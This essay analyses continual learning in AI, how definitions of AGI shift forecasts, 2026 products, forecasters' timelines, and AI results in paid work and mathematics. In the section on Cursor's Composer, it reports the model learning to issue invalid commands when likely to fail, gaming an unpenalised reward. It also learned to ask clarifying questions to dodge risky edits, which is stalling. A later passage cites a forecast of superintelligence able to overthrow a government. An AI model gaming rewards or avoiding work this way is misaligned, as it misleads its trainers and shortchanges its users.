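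Byrnes describes a model as reading its context afresh for every token, which is slightly misleading. The cache keeps what each layer computed about the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to reread the textbook each time. But it can't send the conclusions of its upper layers back to the lower ones except by writing them down. The two sides therefore disagree about how much understanding a model can put into a few sentences and recover almost at once when it reads them. People can do this with ideas they already know well. Maria, for example, understands a great deal from "the supplier went bankrupt". It is much less clear that notes can do this for ideas that are new to the reader.

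After Byrnes made his prediction, GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it learned ARC-AGI-3 games by writing notes in its own shorthand. That is some evidence for the reply. But the games involve familiar ideas such as objects and movement, and a few levels don't build up as many layers of new concepts as a mathematics course does.

### An experiment that would help decide

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. A fair test would need at least three versions of the same model. The first would have frozen weights, the textbooks, unlimited time to reason and a place to keep notes. The second would have the same resources but also update its weights as it studied the textbooks. The third would have had linear algebra in its original training, to show how well a model of that size could do. All three would answer questions the textbooks don't cover.

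If the frozen model's scores kept rising with more reasoning until they approached the other models' scores, Byrnes would be wrong. If they levelled off early while the model with changing weights kept improving, he would be right, at least for models of that size. If both failed, we would learn little about notes, because a few textbooks may be too little data for current ways of changing the weights. The frozen model should also practise learning other subjects from its own notes beforehand, since the reply depends on models acquiring that skill.

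Such an experiment would be expensive, and linear algebra would be hard to remove from the training data because it is used throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and AI. Researchers could instead invent a branch of mathematics and vary how many new ideas a question depends on. If Byrnes's argument is right, a frozen model should do reasonably well on questions that need one or two new ideas, then fail abruptly as the chain of ideas gets longer, even with unlimited written reasoning. If the reply is right, performance should decline much more gradually.

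Byrnes's claim about imitation is easier to test. Several papers report networks that learn how to learn by imitating recordings of another program's progress. Byrnes objects that the imitators may only be learning good tactics from the later part of the recordings. He suggests ending the recordings well before the original program stops improving, then checking whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything it saw.

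One commenter tried something similar on a very small scale, training a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The training recordings were 50 steps long, and the network, with its weights frozen, kept learning up to step 100. So a frozen network can copy some learning methods beyond the length of its training examples. But this method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is far simpler than adjusting millions of weights.

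Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, it may not matter much in practice. The commenter who defended written reasoning also argued that automating AI research may not require learning that deep, because models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science from training. Most jobs, including Maria's, require many new facts but few entirely new concepts.

### What companies have put into use

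Products announced in 2026 reflect this division fairly closely. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was adding a feature called dreaming to its service for running AI agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes or a team's preferences, and reorganises the agents' stored memories. The customer can approve the changes before they take effect. Despite its name, dreaming has little in common with Patel's proposal. It changes the notes, and the announcement mentions no change to the weights.

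Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. The agents remembered, for example, how to get around problems with particular file types. They had been doing badly before, since a sixfold increase is possible only if they completed at most about one task in six. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen notes can make a large difference when an agent keeps failing for the same reason.

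Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does change the weights. Its Tab model, which suggests edits, learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions people will accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result for loss of ability. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions a day.

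In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest but could add up over many cycles. The model also learned two habits that Cursor didn't want. It learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor had been discarding those examples and so never penalised them. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed both and changed the rewards.

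This is real learning from experience, but very different from Maria's. Every user gets the same new weights, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches of data to make progress. If a programmer explained her company's unusual naming scheme, the remark would have almost no effect on the next version. A file of notes would record it immediately, but only for her company.

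None of these products changes a model's weights to suit one customer as the model works. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be a step in that direction. A large bank with thousands of programmers might generate enough data to do this with present methods. A hospital with one buyer would probably need either a method that learns from her remarks roughly as quickly as she learns, or very good notes.

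## How does the choice of definition change the forecast?

In June 2025, Patel made two forecasts that he would bet on at even odds. The first was that by 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people who owe him invoices. The second was that by 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

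The taxes example tests performance, and the video editor example tests learning. Neither is a full definition of AGI, but switching between these two kinds of standard can move one forecaster's date by four years.

Patel reached both dates by loose analogy and said his uncertainty was very wide. He thought AI was about as good at using computers as GPT-2 had been at language, and it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He had no trend to extrapolate for continuous learning. He saw no obvious way to build it into existing models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so he thought another seven years might be enough.

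### A reply from one of the authors of *AI 2027*

A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, accepted the essay's first date and rejected the second. His median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved a year later, to 2028, since he wrote the scenario. He is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, because Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the same change in Kokotajlo's view.

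Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI programmer in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. But he also saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He argued that research on algorithms would speed up once AI could do the programming, and again when AI took over the rest of the research. Ideas that had seemed likely to come in 2032 would then arrive within months.

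If research at its ordinary pace would take from early 2028 until 2032 to produce a human-like learner, producing one in less than a year would require research to move at least four or five times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt's median date for the world changing dramatically was about 2032, similar to Patel's date, but he agreed less with Patel's reasons. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job from as little experience as the best humans need. Developers could make up for slow learning by building many practice tasks, using more computing power where feedback was scarce, and teaching each skill once and sharing it with every copy of the model.

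Greenblatt also doubted, on numerical grounds, that fully human learning would come early. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as much as a person from each experience, with as little computation, could therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once if it had enough useful experience to learn from. If a definition of AGI requires human efficiency in both experience and computation, AGI in that sense would arrive at nearly the same time as superintelligence.

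Patel and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI that still learns badly can take over AI research and invent a better learner. If it can, a definition based on performance and one based on learning may give dates only months apart. They would also give similar dates if, as Patel argued, AI can't do most jobs until it learns well. The dates diverge if AI can do most work while learning badly and research doesn't speed up much.

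### How Patel's date moved

In December 2025, Patel still thought it was contradictory to expect AGI soon while being enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. If developers were close to a human-like learner, he argued, they had little reason to train models on one checkable skill after another. Kokotajlo's view avoids the contradiction because the checkable skills include those needed for AI research, and the better learner comes after them.

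By November 2026, Patel had largely come round to this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

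Patel was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics, as well as by evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Models that could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 were solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there was little evidence these models could ask powerful new questions. Patel answers that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do. A company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and it can often measure that.

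Patel's opinion of how current models learn has hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion of AI that improves AI, he says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." But an AI that matched the best experts in every field could presumably learn a client's taste, so his date for human-like learning has in effect moved from 2032 to 2030 or earlier. He changed his mind about automated research but kept the same definition of AGI.

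Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The game measures learning, so automated researchers could work on learning directly. But a game can take an afternoon, while testing whether an assistant becomes a better hospital buyer over six months takes six months. Automated researchers would need a shorter test that predicts the six-month result, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

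Nathan Lambert accepts part of the argument for acceleration. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of AI chips within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI could do most of the engineering in AI research without human-like learning arriving much sooner.

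### When AGI needs several traits at once

A learning-based definition of AGI may require lifelong accumulation, real-time updating and social modelling. Under such a definition, AGI arrives only when the last of these three traits does. A forecaster who forecasts each trait separately still has to judge how closely the three are connected.

Suppose each of the three traits has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If the traits are independent, the chance of having all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are fully correlated, so that a single discovery brings all three or none arrive, the chance is 50%.

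Automated research could connect the three traits less tightly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI automates AI research in time. If it does, each trait has a 90% chance of arriving by 2032, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each trait's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of having all three is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or about 36.5%.

| How the traits are connected | Each trait by 2032 | All three by 2032 |
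|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 12.5% |
| All helped by automated research | 50% | 36.5% |
| Fully correlated | 50% | 50% |

People who expect automated research to speed everything up have another reason to worry less about definitions. They think the traits are likely to arrive close together, so requiring all three makes little difference to the forecast.

The effect on dates depends on how quickly each trait's chance rises. If three traits are independent, the chance of having all of them reaches 50% when each has a chance of about 79%, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. If the latest of the three separate medians were 2032 but each trait reached 80% only in 2040, the median date for the whole definition would be just before 2040. Using the latest separate median as the forecast would therefore give a date about eight years too early.

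Some traits may already have arrived. If the results on ARC-AGI-3 count as real-time updating, two traits remain, and the chance of getting both by 2032 doubles to 25% if the traits are independent. Someone who insists that real-time updating requires changes to the weights would still count it as missing. Forecasters can therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they agree about everything that AI will be able to do.

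How long an extra requirement delays AGI also depends on when the delay falls. In his June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year and couldn't keep doing so beyond this decade. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply. If so, an extra requirement that would otherwise push AGI just past 2030 might delay it by many years.

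Performance-based definitions combine requirements too, since automating 95% of remote jobs takes many different abilities. But a system can meet a threshold below 100% while lacking some of them, so whether it needs to be able to learn can depend on the exact threshold. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with no long-term memory storage could still count as AGI if the threshold were 90%, while a 95% threshold would require at least half of the ten points for storage.

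### Extrapolating each gap

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Laura Hiscott use the higher threshold. For each ability on which GPT-5 lost points, they ask how large an advance is needed: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer.

Several of the gaps were clearly narrowing. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that rate of 27 points in 15 months, models would have closed the remaining 18 points by about June 2026. On MindCube, a test of remembering how a space is laid out, scores rose from 38.8% with GPT-4o to 59.7% with GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott reasonably expected ordinary engineering to close these gaps.

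The forecast had less evidence to draw on for intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. For long-term memory storage, there was no upward trend to extrapolate, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

Khoja and Hiscott call this the most uncertain gap, but judge that one standard breakthrough would probably close it. Their evidence is that the leading companies were giving it a lot of attention and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there were many promising ideas close to existing ones. This evidence is fairly weak, because company heads have reasons to sound optimistic and many promising research ideas fail.

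Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If ordinary engineering can deal with everything except memory storage, most of the uncertainty in this forecast comes from memory storage, the one gap he couldn't extrapolate, rather than from the many measured trends.

### Refusing to forecast

In *Continual Learning*, Christian Henning draws the opposite conclusion from the same two zeros. He argues that forecasters can extrapolate progress in language or reasoning because it follows a measurable trend, but that forecasting is impossible where there is no measurable progress. If general intelligence requires continual learning, he writes, "any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion".

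Henning is right that we can't infer from the zeros when the ability will arrive. But the zeros depend heavily on the rules of the test, and other measures, such as gains on *Continual Learning Bench*, are no longer at zero.

Scores that have stayed flat can also rise abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores rose from under 1% to over 60% between May and September 2026, even with the standard setup. Anyone extrapolating from the scores in May would have missed this, which supports Henning's distrust of confident timelines. It also shows that a score near zero is poor evidence that an ability is far away. People who have to make plans still need a range of dates, and if they know very little, that range should be wide and include early dates.

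### Reasoning from how long the last advance took

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander replies to people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates when the next big advance will come from little more than the ages of past advances. Transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen, so he expects the next advance as big as transformers in about nine years and the next as big as deep learning in about sixteen. He gives each a 25% chance of coming much sooner, within three and five years respectively.

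The reasoning assumes that we are looking at a random moment between two advances. Let *T* be the number of years since the last one. The fraction of the whole interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the next advance came in exactly *t* years, that fraction would be *T/(T + t)*. A longer wait would make the fraction smaller, so

*P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)*

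To find the median, we set the chance of a longer wait to one half, which gives *t = T*. For a 25% chance that the advance has arrived, the chance of a longer wait must be three quarters, which gives *t = T/3*. When *T* is nine and sixteen years, *T/3* is 3 and 5.3 years, matching Alexander's figures.

The same formula gives very different dates if we start the clock from other events.

| Clock starts from | Years passed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
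|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Discovery of catastrophic forgetting | 35 | 11.7 years | 35 years | 105 years |

Alexander doesn't calculate the first and last rows. The first row fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that continual learning needs an advance like the reasoning models, and its median of 2028 is close to Khoja's. The last row treats continual learning as a problem that researchers have failed to solve for more than 35 years. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula doesn't account for far fewer people working on the problem for most of that time.

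Alexander recognises that more researchers are looking for new ideas, and that AI systems eventually will be too, but that the easiest ideas have already been found. He thinks the net effect will be faster advances than the rule predicts. He also argues that a new method would become useful quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

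He also assumes, without discussing it, that the next advance will be the one AGI needs. The rule only gives a date for the next advance of a certain size, so someone waiting for continual learning could get a revolutionary way of generating video instead. His main conclusion is still sound, because needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself make AGI distant. He remarked that people who thought language models were enough also expected AGI to take about three to five years. That comparison is out of date, since several of them now expect it much sooner.

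### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

The predicted dates for some forecasts of human-like learning are now close. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Andrej Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away, which is hard to turn into a date.

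With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong on any ordinary reading. The problem came up in a September podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese article by 张 about the discussion, reports the views of Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that trains models. O'Neill said that when developers repeatedly update a model in small steps for a single business or task, it starts to lose general abilities after a few hundred updates, whether they train it on examples or use on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model keeps its abilities but also takes in little new knowledge.

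Richard Sutton is more optimistic about forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in the interview with Sequoia Capital. But he co-founded Oak Lab to work on continual learning, so he doesn't seem to think anyone has solved it yet.

Douglas could reply that "satisfying" doesn't have to mean human-like. Models now learn unfamiliar games quickly, and agents keep useful notes between sessions. Because he gave no test, nobody can conclusively show he was wrong.

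A precise test can also be unsatisfactory. In the September discussion, the researchers expected developers to go from releasing a new model every three months to releasing one every week, every day and eventually every hour, at which point continual learning would be solved. Anyone could check how often models are released, but Cursor already retrains Composer in about five hours, and Composer still learns almost nothing from a single programmer's remark.

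Kokotajlo commented on Patel's essay that *AI 2027* describes a similar path, in which training rounds go from weekly to daily and a growing share of the data comes from real work. The scenario has a clumsy version of this in early 2027 and a more elegant one by the middle of the year. Composer is ahead of that schedule if judged only by how often its weights change. Patel had also expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning before one that learned like a person, and Composer fits that description fairly well.

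Lambert made a more modest prediction in his reply to Patel on Interconnects. He expected better context management in 2026 and, in 2027, learning within the context window that "feels like rapid adaptation". New memory features for agents fit the first part, and the second isn't due yet.

Forecasts of overall AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. By November 2026, the same group thought that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

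### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures group's latest forecasts. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

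They changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. They projected from this estimate in several ways. Extending recent improvements in AI's research judgement gives a SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI companies report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match their reading of METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

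These methods rely on much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. In August, the probability of the current speed-up was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of the model. Lifland and colleagues have several explanations for the miss but couldn't settle on one, and they warn that they published in a hurry.

None of these projections separately estimates how well AI learns on the job. If poor learning were already slowing AI's research, that should show up as smaller productivity gains. But a trend can't reveal an obstacle that AI hasn't reached yet. For example, models might do well on short experiments but fail at projects that depend on months of accumulated judgement.

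Performance milestones can also be hard to connect to measurements. The group's earlier forecasts concerned an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, AI Futures moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast relied on the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to project how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

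In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that people discussing timelines are often forecasting different things. Some mean when a system will exist, others when it will visibly affect the world, and others when people will no longer be able to change what happens.

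Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is closest to the last of these. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in the September discussion that AI might surpass top human experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three to four years. Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

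| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Does it require learning on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Only as much as AI research needs |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Only as much as AI research needs |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes, as one of the cognitive tasks |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Not necessarily |
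| Khoja | Score above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework | 50% by end of 2028 | At least half the points for memory storage |
| Schulman | AI better than top experts at all computer work | Perhaps 2029–2030 | Probably, since jobs involve it |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Probably, since jobs involve it |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | Probably, since jobs involve it |
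| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Probably, since jobs involve it |

Khoja's forecast is from October 2025, and the others are from September to November 2026. Kokotajlo and Erdil expect the same outcome at very different times, so much of the spread does not come from definitions. But definitions matter much more for some forecasters than for others. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 and think TED-AI could easily follow the same year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI by 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. If that AI could learn new games by playing them, AI would meet a definition based on learning games about 13 years before it met one based on full automation.

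A definition based on learning at work also takes longer to confirm. Under Patel's test, the video editor has six months to get to know his channel. If a developer released a system in July 2027 that could pass, nobody could be sure of that until early 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to take over research at a leading company by then.

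## Has the lack of human-like learning held AI back?

Human-like learning is a useful benchmark only if AI systems that lack it also fail at things people care about. In a December 2025 essay, Patel wrote that models were getting more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He blamed the gap mainly on the models' inability to learn on the job, because every job involves many small skills specific to one workplace.

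He admitted that he had misjudged this sort of thing before. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that such work required more than he had realised.

The year since then is a fairly good test. Leading models improved enormously, but the ones on sale still didn't build up skill over months in one workplace the way a person does. If the lack of this kind of learning was the main obstacle, their usefulness in paid work should have lagged far behind their test scores.

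### What the training budgets show

Patel thought AI companies' spending supported his view. The companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments that taught AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so Patel took the spending as a sign that the companies didn't expect models to learn such things on the job soon. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, when developers paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into code.

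Building practice environments for AI models is slow. Mechanize, which supplies them, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure observed in a leading model (cited in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*).

Patel saw the same problem in robotics. With very little practice, a person can learn to do useful work with an existing robot by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough for many tasks. A human-like learner could presumably do the same. Developers instead had to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

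The spending is good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't easily pick up these skills by themselves, but weaker evidence of what companies expected to happen next. A company that expected to have a human-like learner in two years would still want to sell a model that could use Excel now, and the sales would help pay for the research.

Human workers also need a lot of expensive preparation. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* gives the example of American doctors, who go through college, medical school and years of residency. It also quotes an estimate by Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and that a little less than half of this learning happens on the job. If that is roughly right, most human learning for work also happens in advance.

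### Paid work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

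That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Anthropic's revenue also rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

For comparison, METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. By these measures, models became useful about as quickly as they became impressive, contrary to Patel's prediction.

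The comparison is rough, since a score that starts near zero is easier to multiply. Fable 5.2 is also well ahead of its rivals, with three other models in Anthropic's comparison scoring between 18% and 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Some of the earlier rise came from better software and bigger budgets. The Center for AI Safety let agents operate ordinary desktop programs, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

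More importantly, the Remote Labor Index leaves out most of what worried Patel. Each project comes with a client's brief and all the necessary files, because the original freelancer may never have worked for the client. Maria's work at the hospital was much less like this in her first week and not at all like this in her sixth month. The index therefore shows that AI can become much more useful without learning on the job, at least in work that employers already give to strangers.

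Poor memory over a long project did not explain the failures either. If models lost track of what they had learned during a project, they should have done worse on projects that took people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that they did not. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and testing a real-time game, which can be quick for a professional.

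The revenue figures are mixed evidence for Patel. He had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after making considerable progress on continual learning. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would earn $68 billion a year without having made that progress. Its growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, which would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year.

But Patel also argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do what knowledge workers do, because these workers earn tens of trillions in wages. If those wages total $20 trillion, Anthropic's revenue is about one three-hundredth of them. So AI probably still lacks something important, though we can't tell from revenue whether that is human-like learning.

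Patel's essay suggests another possible reason. A small number of very good workers produce much of the value in knowledge work, so a model that matches the average worker may be worth less than its test scores imply. If so, revenue could rise abruptly once models match the best workers, even if the models still learn badly.

Companies can also change the work to suit AI. Mowshowitz predicted in 2025 that people would build around what models could do, even if the models didn't fit "existing human-shaped holes". Nathan Lambert argued on Interconnects that AI doesn't have to be a drop-in replacement for a person to count as AGI. Even if an employer never gets an AI that learns the way Maria does, it could have every supplier and nurse enter their preferences in a form that an AI can read.

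Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) is better evidence for Patel. The research group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models differed this much in usefulness even though they are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

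### Programming and research

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt made a competing prediction in a reply to Patel, which Mowshowitz reprints. He thought something other than learning on the job limited AI on most useful tasks. Programming agents at the time could not match a person with three hours to work, and he thought this was because they were confused or bad at working independently.

Greenblatt was right about programming. The time horizon of public models was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now puts it at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Developers achieved this while still freezing the weights after training. But each task is separate, so a model can do well without remembering anything from the previous one.

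AI also does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A worker who couldn't learn on the job would struggle in most research teams, so such a rapid increase would be surprising if this kind of learning were essential for research.

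The remaining 74% may be harder. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Models may be able to run and check experiments long before they can choose a research direction whose value will be clear only a year later.

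### Mathematics as a test of new ideas

A stronger claim is that frozen models can't produce new ideas and can only reuse what they learned in training. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because they have no published solutions to copy.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent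 and a single prompt. This process has no equivalent of the years that a mathematician might spend getting to know a problem.

One of the results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down its middle. Mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of it, though this took more than the usual procedure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis on 20 November.

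djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. A model needs only one counterexample to disprove a general claim and might find it by trying a huge number of cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case, including those nobody has tried. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

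Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. The paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for studying the primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that the model used a technique of his in "deeply creative" solutions to two extremely different problems. He had considered the technique his own trick, and he says that mathematicians generally have only a few tricks, which they reuse. So combining old methods in unexpected ways is a large part of human mathematical creativity too.

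This refutes the claim that frozen models produce nothing new, but not Steven Byrnes's narrower claim that a frozen model could not do the equivalent of years of study and create a new branch of mathematics. To refute that, one would want to see a frozen model invent a set of concepts, work out what follows from them, and keep building on the results.

There are already small signs of this. The model also settled whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a definition, and relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Later work could thus build on earlier work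 through papers, without any change to the model's weights. Human mathematicians also build on one another's papers, but people in most other jobs record what they learn less completely.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that counting theorems is the wrong way to judge mathematical work, because its real product is human understanding and proofs are only a by-product. That is a reasonable view of why people do mathematics, but it matters less for what frozen models can do, since a correct proof of an open problem is a discovery even if nobody has understood it yet.

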